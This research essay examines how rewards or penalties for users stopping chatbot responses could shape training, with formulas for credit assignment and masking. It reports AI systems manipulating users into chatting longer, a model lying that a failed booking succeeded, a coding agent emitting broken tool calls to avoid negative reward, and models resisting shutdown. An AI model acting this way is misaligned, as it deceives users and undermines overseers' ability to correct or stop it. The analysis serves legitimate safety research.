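All five tactics kept people chatting longer, and "one more thing" worked best. It had an advantage because participants had to send a message to hear the rest, but most of the extra messages came after that first reply. The tactic worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

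Curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages under every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who kept chatting after one of the five replies, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

These participants were leaving a conversation, while a user who presses stop is cutting off a message. Still, a promise inside a response requires even less of the user, who only has to wait. The ratings also suggest which wording might persist when training combines several rewards. Begging made people much more likely to want to give up the app, so a reward based on complaints or continued use might discourage it. "One more thing" had no significant effect on that intention, so such a reward might not discourage it, although people rated even this reply as more manipulative than the neutral one.

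Users of companion apps describe more extreme cases. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and most also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them into talking longer and begged for their love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. A study this small can't show how common this is.

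In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, and over 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and the romantic messages came from users as well as chatbots, so people who were already attached may have talked for longer anyway.

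None of this research shows why the chatbots write this way. Training on engagement is one possible cause, but a companion chatbot may also be following instructions to play a needy character or imitating dialogue from fiction.

### Selecting and training for users' reactions

Two years earlier, Chai, the company with the lowest rate of the five, had published an account of selecting replies for engagement. Irvine and colleagues labeled a reply engaging if the user sent another message and unengaging if the user asked the app to regenerate it. They trained a small model to predict these labels. The chatbot then wrote several candidate replies, typically four, and the app showed the one that model scored highest.

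In live comparisons, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. The chatbot's weights didn't change. Conversations could have been longer because the selected replies were more entertaining or because they made it harder to leave, and the measure doesn't distinguish these.

Selection alone can make a rare pattern common. Suppose 5% of candidates contain a cliffhanger and the scoring model always scores those highest. With four candidates, users see a cliffhanger in $1-0.95^4$ of replies, or about 19%. If the developer then trains the chatbot to imitate the replies users saw, about 19% of new candidates contain one, and selecting from four again raises the share users see to 56%. Irvine and colleagues planned a loop of this kind, in which they would retrain both the chatbot and the scoring model on new conversations.

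The experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give negative feedback if the model admitted it. The model learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Asking for more details keeps the user waiting for a booking that the model can't make.

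The researchers also tried using a second model to remove harmful examples from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. A developer who filtered out every response that says "please don't stop" might likewise end up with a model that hints more often that the best part is still to come.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the training. Reading the model's private reasoning was also an unreliable check, because in the therapy-like conversations the model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. A model that habitually discourages users from stopping it might give similar reasons for keeping them reading.

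Training for an audience can also affect accuracy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each item, 20 simulated people chose between them, and training favored the version most of them preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

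With that variant, Qwen3-8B won 57.5% of comparisons against its untrained version on social media posts. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, although it was instructed to stay truthful. Llama-3.1-8B's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Across both models, both variants and five kinds of harmful content, the rate of harmful content rose in 18 of 20 cases, often by less than one percentage point.

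The simulated audience was a reasonable guide to real people in the one case El and Zou checked. When they showed people pairs of product descriptions by Llama, people chose the trained model's version 56% of the time.

The direction of the change depends on the training signal. For example, when Meta trained a model on Love reactions, the model learned to say goodbye more often, whereas a reward for longer conversations would favor the opposite.

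### Teaser endings in ChatGPT

In early 2026, ChatGPT users began to notice answers that ended with a teaser. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes an answer about a layered haircut that ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake" that stylists make, without saying what it was. MediaCat interpreted such endings as an attempt to increase engagement. On March 16, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…".

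Some people suspected that the model had learned the habit through reinforcement learning. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* tested this by running models without a system prompt, the instructions a company places before each conversation. A question about raking a yard had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website, but it produced none in 450 runs with GPT-5 models. There were also none in 864 answers to general questions from eight models by three companies.

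The teasers also seemed to appear in several ChatGPT models at once and later disappear from all of them together, which suggests a change in the system prompt. This evidence is not conclusive, because the timing comes from social media posts, and the researcher acknowledges that earlier training may have made the habit easy to trigger. Still, a developer who finds more teasers after a release should check the system prompt before blaming the reward.

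A stop penalty would favor teasers near the beginning or middle of a response, when the user can still interrupt. A teaser at the end encourages the user to send another message, but it can't prevent a stop because the response is already over.

### Corrigibility and the off switch

AI safety researchers study a more general version of this incentive in work on *corrigibility*, which means accepting correction or shutdown. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) defines a goal as corrigible if it gives an agent no reason to avoid shutdown or changes to its goal that come through proper channels. Most goals don't meet this definition, because an agent usually achieves less of its goal if someone switches it off.

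Hudson illustrates this with a small game. An agent can carry out its task directly or unplug its off switch first, and it also decides whether to obey stop requests. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for the task and loses 1 point for unplugging the switch, and a human who sees the task begin will want to stop it.

| What the agent does | Reward under the original goal | Reward under Hudson's corrigible goal |
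|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone, ignores requests | 10 | 10 |
| Unplugs the switch, ignores requests | 9 | 9 |
| Unplugs the switch, obeys requests | 9 | 9.1 |
| Leaves the switch alone, obeys requests | 0 | 10.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by ignoring the human. If it cannot ignore requests, only the last two rows remain, and unplugging the switch earns 9 instead of 0.

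A chat model can't ignore the stop button, but it can make the user less likely to press it. Training rewards this even if a stopped response earns 0 instead of −1, as long as a finished one earns more than 0.

Hudson's corrigible goal scores each action by the reward the agent could expect if it were free to refuse the stop, plus a small bonus (0.1 in the table) for accepting the stop. Unplugging the switch now lowers the score by 1 and gains nothing, so the agent leaves the switch alone and obeys. Hudson tested this in two simple simulated worlds. To apply it to a chat response, a developer would have to estimate how good the response would have been if the user had let it finish.

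Carey and Everitt, whose earlier proposal Hudson reviews, set two further requirements. An agent should keep people informed enough to stop it whenever they should, and stopping it should do no harm. A chat model can fail the first requirement even though the stop button always works, for example by hiding an error or hinting at a trick that doesn't exist. The agent that keeps the recovered files in memory fails the second.

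### From wording to resisting shutdown

A habit of using words to discourage interruption could develop into resistance to shutdown only if, among other conditions, the agent had other ways to prevent a stop. A coding agent may have some, such as starting a process that keeps running after the user presses Escape, or editing the settings that control its permissions.

Training would also have to reward such actions, or the model would have to generalize from the wording to the actions by learning something as broad as "avoid being stopped". A model that has learned only to write "the key step comes next" has no reason to edit its permissions. The tendency would then have to persist through any other training that teaches the model to accept shutdown.

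In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, harmful behavior learned on one kind of task often appeared on others, which is some evidence that habits spread between conversations. Going from discouraging a shutdown with words to blocking it is a larger step. Hudson cites work in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, but this doesn't show that a stop penalty would produce such behavior. The robots that Luo and colleagues penalized for human interventions learned their tasks well, but they couldn't talk to the operator or disable the controls, so they had little opportunity to resist.

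No published experiment appears to have shown that a stop penalty leads a model to resist shutdown. A developer could test for this by training two copies of an agent, only one of them with a stop penalty on its chat responses. Both would then work on a long task in a sealed test environment, where they would receive a shutdown notice partway through and have a way to delay the shutdown. If the penalized copy delayed it more often, the habit of discouraging interruption would have spread from the model's wording to its actions.

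## Which words of a partial response to blame

When a user stops a response because something in it is wrong, the log records where the text broke off but not which words were at fault. *From Reasoning to Agentic* counts 56 core methods for deciding which parts of a model's output deserve credit or blame. The simplest methods assign every token the same credit or blame.

### The same penalty for every token

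GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, is one of these. Imagine that four people ask how to recover a deleted file and each gets a different response. Three responses finish and earn 1. One user presses stop, so the fourth earns −1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the formula for the advantage of response $i$:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

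The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each finished response has an advantage of 0.58 and the stopped one has −1.73. Every token in the stopped response receives that advantage. If the response began with correct advice to check the trash folder and went wrong in the next sentence, the advice gets the same penalty as the mistake.

This does less harm if the other responses share the opening. Suppose all four begin with the trash folder. The three finished responses contribute 0.58 each and the stopped one contributes −1.73, which adds up to zero. Over many responses to one prompt, the penalties on harmless text tend to cancel, while those on the mistake remain. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that methods that treat all tokens equally often perform well, and this canceling may help explain why. But a live product usually writes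 one response per prompt, so the developer needs a lot of data before the errors cancel.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem. If only one of 20 users stops a response, that response has an advantage of −4.36. If ten do, each stopped response has an advantage of only −1. The division therefore penalizes a stopped response most when the stop is most likely to have happened by chance.

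### How length dilutes the penalty

GRPO also averages over the tokens in each response. When a user stops a response after 50 tokens, each token's share of the penalty is −1.73/50, or about −0.035. When the stop comes after 500 tokens, the share is about −0.0035, a tenth as much, even if both users objected to the same mistake. This adds to the model's incentive to delay errors.

Averaging also means that the contributions from different responses no longer cancel. Suppose the three finished responses have 300 tokens each and the stopped one has 150. Each token of the shared opening gets 3 × 0.58/300 = 0.0058 from the finished responses and −1.73/150 = −0.0115 from the stopped one. The total is negative, so training makes a correct opening less likely just because the stopped text is shorter.

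Liu and colleagues identified the length bias in models that reason through mathematics problems. To correct it, their method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), drops both divisions and scales all responses by the same constant. Before that scaling, every token of the stopped response gets −1.5 and every token of a finished response gets 0.5, so the weights on the shared opening again sum to zero.

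They compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a small model. Responses grew longer under both, but under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter. They also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older policy gradient method, and found the length bias in all of them, although PPO's formula doesn't include it.

The bias may matter especially for stopped responses because it makes penalized text longer. In *RL in Name Only* (2025), models trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones.

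*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear gain in performance from Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer without becoming more accurate. With a stop penalty, a comparable warning sign would be stops that come later without becoming rarer. Even without the divisions, the correct opening of a stopped response gets the same penalty as the error.

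### How far readers lag behind the text

A developer might instead penalize only the last few tokens before the stop, but the user has probably not read them. *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (Xiao and Yang, 2025) puts GPT-4o's average speed at about 60 tokens a second, and *Andes* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2024) uses a reading speed of 4.8 tokens a second. At those speeds, after ten seconds the model has produced 600 tokens and the user has read about 50. If the user presses stop then, they would not have reached the last 50 tokens for almost another two minutes.

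Comfortable reading speeds vary a good deal. Xiao and Yang had people adjust the speed of a streamed passage until it felt comfortable. Across ten passages, 6 words a second was fast enough for 65% of readers, and 13 for 95%. People preferred a slower speed for an explanation of economics than for a bedtime story. Even at 13 words a second, a reader would have read only about 175 of the 600 tokens.

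The lag also depends on how busy the servers are. In one test in *Andes*, a server under moderate load produced 11 tokens a second. At that rate, the server has produced 110 tokens after ten seconds, and the user has read 48 of them. To estimate what someone had read, a developer therefore needs to know when each token appeared and where the text ended.

Users can stop a response partly because they see it getting too long, even if they haven't read all of it. But they can't have stopped it because of a factual error in a sentence they hadn't reached.

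### Penalties based on timing

When Luo and colleagues trained robots, they penalized the last step before a human intervened. This rule needs only the position of the stop. It works if the person reacts within one step, which is unlikely when a step is a single token. A sentence is a more realistic unit for text, but the rule still fails if the reader is several sentences behind.

A fading penalty allows for some delay. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, trained a robot arm with a penalty on the three steps before each intervention:

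$$\tilde r_{t-i}=r_{t-i}-0.05\times0.6^{\,i},\qquad i=0,1,2$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward and $\tilde r$ is the reward after the penalty. The penalty is 0.05 for the last step, 0.03 for the one before it and 0.018 for the one before that. It shrinks because earlier steps are less certain to have contributed to the problem. The developer has to choose how far back the penalty reaches, and an error before that point gets no penalty. The robot takes seven steps a second, so three steps cover less than half a second.

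On an easy task of fitting a peg into a hole, the full method reached 100% success in eight minutes. Without the fading penalty, the robot reached only 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. But when the researchers stopped training it to imitate the human's actions, success fell to 20%. A user who stops a response provides no action to imitate, so a fading penalty may work less well for text.

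Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, applied a single penalty, as large as the one for a collision, when a human took control of a simulated car. They did not penalize what happened next because the human was driving by then. In a chat, nothing follows the stop, so this rule amounts to penalizing the last sentence. The rule matters more for a coding agent whose user interrupts, fixes the code by hand and lets the agent continue. The developer would need a log that separates the user's edits from the agent's, and would apply one penalty however long the repair took.

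None of these rules carries over directly to a language model. In the basic policy gradient, a token's weight depends on the sum of all rewards from that token onward, so a reward of −1 on the last sentence counts in full against every earlier sentence, just as a single score for the whole text would. With a fading penalty, the order even reverses, because the earliest of the three steps accumulates −0.098 and the last gets only −0.05. Res-HIL also trains a critic, a network that estimates the future reward of each action, so it can learn which actions make an intervention more likely. Without a critic, a developer would have to set the tokens' advantages directly.

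### Allowing for reaction time

TAMER, a method for training agents with a person's approval and disapproval, treats the delay as a matter of probability. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), people trained a simulated car by pressing keys for good and bad behavior. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to judge a single action. The credit for an action that began $t_i$ seconds before the key press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it is

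$$c_i=\int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

The function $f$ describes how likely each delay is. Knox and Stone gave no credit for anything that happened in the last 0.2 seconds, because people can't react that quickly. For the car, they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. On average, the cars trained this way did better in their first five attempts than cars that learned without a person.

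*Deep TAMER* (2017) tried a much wider range of delays, from 0.28 to 4 seconds. The review *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the best choice as unclear and largely unexplored. The right delays for text are unknown, but someone reading a technical answer may need several seconds to decide that a sentence is wrong and find the stop button.

A developer would also have to measure the delay from when the user read each token, not from when it appeared. At 60 tokens a second, the text that appeared 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the stop is only 12 to 36 tokens back, and the user most likely hadn't read it yet. Even with that correction, the calculation assumes an attentive reader who is reacting to one particular thing. Knox and Stone accepted that this assumption would sometimes be wrong. It would fail, for example, when someone loses patience after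 five wordy sentences, none of them bad enough to stop for.

### Looking for the sentence that did the damage

Instead of relying on the clock, a developer can check how each sentence changes the prospects of the response. A language model can restart from any point in a text, so Kazemnejad and colleagues had it continue from each step of a mathematics solution, by default nine times, and counted how often it reached the right answer. The difference between one step and the next gives the advantage:

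$$A_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

$\hat V(s_t)$ is the share of continuations from the text so far that succeed. If 80% succeed from just before a sentence and 20% from just after it, the sentence gets −0.6. Most steps in the solutions changed the chance of success very little, so a penalty spread evenly over the response would fall mostly on text that did little or no harm.

The extra continuations made each round of training up to twice as slow for a model with 7 billion weights and up to five times as slow for one with 1.1 billion. Even so, the larger model reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller one in about one-third. PPO avoids the extra continuations by training a network to predict the values, but for most of training this network was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

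With nine continuations, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, which is small enough to find a disastrous sentence but not a slightly misleading one. The method also needs a way to score each continuation, which is easy in mathematics but hard in chat, where the user never sees the continuations. A developer could train a model to predict whether the user would have stopped each one, but then an honest warning that puts users off would be scored as a mistake. A judge that checks the facts would avoid this problem to the extent that it is reliable.

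The user's next message is a cheaper source of information. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show it to the model and measure how it changes the probability of each token already written:

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the conversation up to the response, $y_i$ is a token in the response, $y_{<i}$ is the text before it and $o$ is the next message. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received large negative advantages. When the next message was an unrelated sum, nearly all the advantages were close to zero.

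The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on every main test, for example from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general helpfulness. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on that test but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding prompts, perhaps because it was less able to interpret the messages. The method can't distinguish fair complaints from attempts to steer the model toward harmful behavior. The model also learns nothing from users who press stop and leave. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the original collection had no second message.

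Without a message, a model can search for the error by itself. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a model quotes the first wrong sentence of a failed solution, and training skips everything before that sentence. If the quote doesn't match the text, training covers the whole response. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) gives the model only a pass or fail, and its corrections to failed solutions still concentrate on a small share of the tokens.

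A user's stop is weaker evidence of an error than a failed mathematics test, and a model told that a good response failed may find fault with it. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) handles a similar problem with length cutoffs by instructing the model that the reasoning in a cut-off attempt may have been on track. A developer could add a note that a user's stop doesn't prove there was an error.

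### Applying the rules to one response

Suppose the model sets out to write six sentences of 20 tokens each about the deleted file:

1. It correctly says to check the trash folder.
2. It gives a command that searches the wrong disk.
3. It explains how to read the command's output.
4. It correctly warns against saving new files to the disk.
5. It starts to explain, correctly, how to check for a backup.
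6. The user presses stop before the model writes this sentence.

The text appears at 11 tokens a second. The user presses stop after 8.2 seconds, when 90 tokens are on the screen and the model is halfway through sentence five. The user reads 4.8 tokens a second, so they have read 39 tokens and are just finishing sentence two.

The table shows how each rule would divide the penalty among the sentences. Both reaction-time rows assume the delay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.28 to 4 seconds. For the change in value, the invented chance of a correct answer is 70% at the start, 80% after sentence one, 20% after sentence two and 15% from sentence three on.

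| Rule | 1 | 2 (error) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty for every token | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 11% |
| Last sentence only, or onset only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Fading over three sentences | 0 | 0 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| Reaction time, from when text appeared | 0 | 0 | 34% | 49% | 17% |
| Reaction time, from when the user read it | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in value | 0 | 92% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
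| Everything from the first wrong sentence | 0 | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |

Three of the rules miss the error completely and put most of the penalty on the two good pieces of advice in sentences four and five. Even giving every token the same penalty works better. The change in value is also the only rule that rewards sentence one.

Allowing for reading time finds the error here only because the estimated reading speed is right. About a quarter of the readers in Xiao and Yang's study preferred a speed of over 7 words a second, about twice the estimate. A user who reads twice as fast as assumed would be near the end of sentence four when pressing stop, perhaps after realizing that the command couldn't work. With that user's true speed, the rule would put 56% of the penalty on sentence three and 44% on sentence four.

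The next message isn't in the table because its effect depends on what the user writes. "That's the wrong disk" should lower the probability of the disk's name in sentence two, and perhaps of the explanation in sentence three. "Never mind" would probably change very little. The disk's name may be only two of the sentence's 20 tokens, so a developer may also want to divide the penalty within a sentence. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) does this for agents by first setting how much credit an action deserves, then dividing that amount among its tokens, so a longer action doesn't automatically get more.

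Showing text at the user's reading speed could make the simple rules work better. *Andes* includes a pacer that does this by holding back extra tokens. With the pacer set to 4.8 tokens a second, this user would have pressed stop with sentence two at the bottom of the screen, and a penalty on the last sentence shown would have fallen on the error. But faster readers would have to wait, because the pacer would show fewer than 4 words a second, and more than a third of the readers in Xiao and Yang's study wanted at least 6.

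## Whether to penalize, omit or re-score a stopped response

Dividing a penalty among the words of a stopped response makes sense only if the response should be penalized. A developer can instead *mask* the response, leaving it out of the training update so that training neither rewards nor penalizes it. Other rules replace the stop penalty with an estimate of how good the response was.

The table shows how six rules treat three stopped answers about the deleted file. In the first, the user found the file in the trash folder and stopped reading. In the second, the user stopped after seeing a command that searches the wrong disk. In the third, the user gave up during an explanation of how disks store files, before any advice appeared. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model's expected score on this question is 0.7. The entries are advantages, so training on a positive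 entry makes the model more likely to produce that text.

| Rule | File found early | Wrong command | Slow preamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the stop as a failure | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Mask the response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge the partial response on its merits | +0.30 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Predict what the full response would have scored | +0.25 | −0.55 | 0 |
| Have the model finish it offline many times and average the scores | +0.25 | −0.55 | 0 |
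| Sort stops by reason, then score | +0.30 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

The last four rows assume accurate judging, predicting and sorting. The predictions use invented chances of 95%, 15% and 70% that the final answer would be correct. The sorting rule counts a slow preamble as a fault.

Masking looks like the cautious alternative to the stop penalty, since a developer who doesn't know why the user stopped can decline to guess.

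### Why masking is not neutral

A masked response has an advantage of zero, the same as a response with an average score. Masking therefore raises the advantage of a response that would have scored below average and lowers that of one that would have scored above it, so the model does better if users stop its worst responses.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and users stop none of them, so the average score is 0.50. If users begin to stop half of the wrong answers and the developer masks those, the average score of the rest rises to 0.50/0.75 = 0.67, although no answer has improved.

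Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, prove that training can pursue this average. Write $F$ for the set of responses that finish, $R$ for a response's score and $q$ for the average score in $F$. Then

$$q=\frac{\sum_{y\in F}\pi(y)\,R(y)}{\sum_{y\in F}\pi(y)},\qquad \nabla q=\mathbb{E}\left[(R-q)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\mid y\in F\right]$$

The right-hand equation follows from differentiating the fraction. It also gives the average policy gradient update when the developer drops unfinished responses and computes the expected reward from only the finished ones. Training this way improves $q$ but does nothing to make responses finish.

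A middle option is to mask stopped responses in the update but still count them, with a low score, in the expected reward. This lowers the expected reward, so finished responses tend to have positive advantages, which favors finishing. For a single prompt, let $S$ be the probability of finishing and $r_{\text{stop}}$ the score of a stopped response. The table shows how strongly each treatment favors finishing when $q=0.7$ and $r_{\text{stop}}=0$.

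| Treatment of stopped responses | Push toward finishing | If 5% are stopped | If 40% are stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized | $q-r_{\text{stop}}$ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Masked, but counted in the expected reward | $(1-S)(q-r_{\text{stop}})$ | 0.035 | 0.28 |
| Masked and not counted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle course works as a brake. It hardly affects a model that users rarely stop, but the push grows if stops become common.

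### How Cursor's model exploited discarded examples

In a post of March 26, 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Composer, Cursor's commercial coding agent, learned to avoid being penalized for failure. Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

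The post doesn't explain how Cursor computes the expected reward, but a simple example shows why this habit would appear mainly on hard tasks. Suppose the expected reward is 0.7 for every task. On a task that the model completes 20% of the time, an honest attempt has an average advantage of −0.5, so the model does better if the example is discarded, which gives an advantage of zero. On a task it completes 90% of the time, an honest attempt averages +0.2, so the model does better by trying. If the expected reward were accurate for each task, an honest attempt would average zero, and the model would gain only by having its worse attempts discarded.

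Composer similarly avoided penalties by asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid editing too eagerly. But Jackson and colleagues report that the incentive to avoid edits never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, so they had to change the reward function. They don't give the new rule.

Masking stops could teach a model to provoke them, though this is an inference from these cases and has not been tested. If the model is likely to get an answer wrong, a tedious opening would make more users stop the response before they reached the error, and the developer would then discard the evidence.

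The incentive would probably be weaker than with broken tool calls. A broken call always gets the example discarded, which raises the average advantage on the hard task from −0.5 to 0. A tedious opening that raises the chance of a stop from 5% to 15% raises the average advantage only from −0.475 to −0.425, a tenth as much. But Cursor's remedy is harder to apply to stops. Cursor could safely count an invalid tool call against the model because it is always a mistake, whereas many stops follow good responses.

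### Experiments with length cutoffs

Researchers have tested masking mainly on reasoning models whose responses reach a length cutoff. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, masks these responses. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, penalizing them would also penalize correct tokens that happened to come before the limit. DAPO also has a gentler option, which keeps the response and subtracts a penalty that grows as it nears the limit:

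$$r\leftarrow r-\lambda\,\max\left(0,\frac{L-L_{\text{safe}}}{L_{\max}-L_{\text{safe}}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response. With $\lambda=1$, a safe length of 12,000 tokens and a limit of 16,000, a response of 14,000 tokens loses 0.5. This penalty has no direct equivalent for user stops, because no fixed length triggers them.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) decided to keep the penalty in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. They trained a model on mathematics with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which at first cut off about 40% of responses. A response without a final answer scored 0, so the average score equaled the probability of finishing times the accuracy of finished responses. In the first 100 training steps, the average rose mainly because more responses finished. The accuracy of finished responses fell sharply and only later began to recover.

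He and colleagues then tried masking cut-off responses. When they left these responses out of both the update and the expected reward, finished responses became more accurate, but more responses hit the limit and overall accuracy fell. They call this "a form of reward hacking". Leaving them out of the update alone gave results in between. Masking brought no gain in accuracy when they tested the models with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, which cut off few responses. The penalty made responses much shorter at similar accuracy, and the model could still learn to write longer ones in later training stages. In their released mathematics model, the average length fell from 12,500 tokens to about 5,400.

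Other results also favor a penalty. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that masking brought no benefit and led to more overlong responses. They suspect that many of these were repetitive and that masking left the model with no signal to stop repeating itself. When they kept the negative reward, the share of overlong responses sometimes jumped but soon came back down. *PAEC* (2026) gave cut-off responses no reward. About a tenth of responses hit the 3,072-token limit at first, and that share fell during training.

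But penalties can also fail. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and its reward collapsed repeatedly when they did not mask cut-off responses. When they masked them in both the update and the critic, which predicts the expected reward, the scores of the few finished responses improved, but nearly all responses eventually hit the limit. Masking them only in the update worked best, though training was still unstable, with a spike in cut-off responses near step 160.

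A penalty can also leave the model with little to learn from. Early in training in *DLER* (2025), about half of the prompts had all 16 responses score zero, mostly because the responses were too long. When all the scores for a prompt are equal, every advantage is zero, so the model learned mainly from easier prompts that it could already solve within the limit.

### Why the results disagree

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest explanation in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They trained a mathematics model in stages with different token limits and compared masking with a penalty at each stage. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, when the limit initially cut off about 30% of responses. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000.

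With a 32,000-token limit, the penalty worked better. The penalized model scored 1.2 points higher on each of two mathematics tests and 1.5 and 2.9 points higher on two coding tests. The mathematics gains are small given that repeated measurements on those tests vary by about 0.7 points. The penalized model still scored higher when both models could write up to 64,000 tokens, so it had not only learned to fit the shorter limit.

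Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found a similar pattern. Masking cut-off responses helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens but much less at 20,000. Many of the responses cut off at the shorter limit contained sound reasoning that needed more room, while at the longer limit the model was more often repeating itself or unable to stop. Penalizing a cut-off response does more harm when its reasoning was sound, and masking it discards a more useful training signal when the response was bad.

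This also fits *rStar2-Agent*. Its limit was only 8,000 tokens, but its responses averaged about 1,000 at the start of training. A response eight times the average length is more likely to be stuck in a loop than to need a little more space.

The Skywork result is harder to explain, because its limit was as short as the one in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* and cut off even more responses. The two teams started from different models and used different training settings, and neither isolated the cause. The evidence on repetition is also mixed. Shang and colleagues suspected that masking let repetition continue, whereas *Tricks or Traps?* reports that masking reduced the proportion of cut-off responses that were repetitive and unable to end. However, that proportion can fall even when the number of repetitive responses stays the same, if other long responses become more common.

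### What carries over to user stops

The main lesson from these experiments is that the best way to treat stopped responses depends on how many of them are bad. A penalty teaches the model something useful if most are bad, but masking does less damage if most are good. A developer can check by having people grade a sample, much as these researchers looked at what the length limit had cut off.

The recommendation to mask stopped responses early in training and penalize them later doesn't carry over to stops made by users. It worked in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* because the researchers kept raising the length limit, so fewer sound responses were cut off. Users don't become more patient from one training stage to the next. As the model improves, a larger share of their stops may fall on good responses, which would be a reason to reduce the penalty over time.

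Masking also discards different evidence in the two cases, because whether a user stops a response depends partly on its content. In the earlier example, where 200 of 1,000 responses were bad, users stopped 60 of the bad ones and 40 of the good ones. Masking removes 30% of the bad responses but only 5% of the good ones, so the share of bad responses in the training data falls from 20% to about 16%. The training data loses many of the examples in which the user noticed an error.

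The experiments show how masking and penalties affect the chance of finishing. But a model can avoid a length cutoff only by writing less, so the results give little evidence about which method it would use to keep a person reading.

### Judging the text the user received

Another option is to ignore the stop and have a judge, either a person or a model, score the partial response. If the user stops after $\tau$ tokens, the reward is

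$$r=J(x,\,y_{\le\tau})$$

where $J$ is the judge's score and $y_{\le\tau}$ is the text up to the stop. This favors putting useful content early and gives full credit for an answer that solved the problem in its first sentence. It can also penalize a slow preamble without assuming that every stop is deserved.

The judge needs a fair standard for unfinished text. A careful proof may look poor after three lines because it has barely begun. To allow for this, the developer could have the model write several other answers to the same prompt, cut them at the same number of tokens and compare them with the stopped response. The model would still have some incentive to reassure users when its answer comes late, since it scores higher if they wait for it. The user also may not have read all the text on the screen.

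*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) shows what building such a judge might involve. Wang, Chen and colleagues collected about 150,000 pieces of work by coding agents, each running from a user's request to the agent's signal that it had finished. They could measure how much of the agent's code survived in the final version for only 4% of these, so they had a language model label every piece for 24 features, such as misunderstanding the request, testing too little, or being followed by a request to undo the work. They then trained a smaller model to predict both the features and the outcome.

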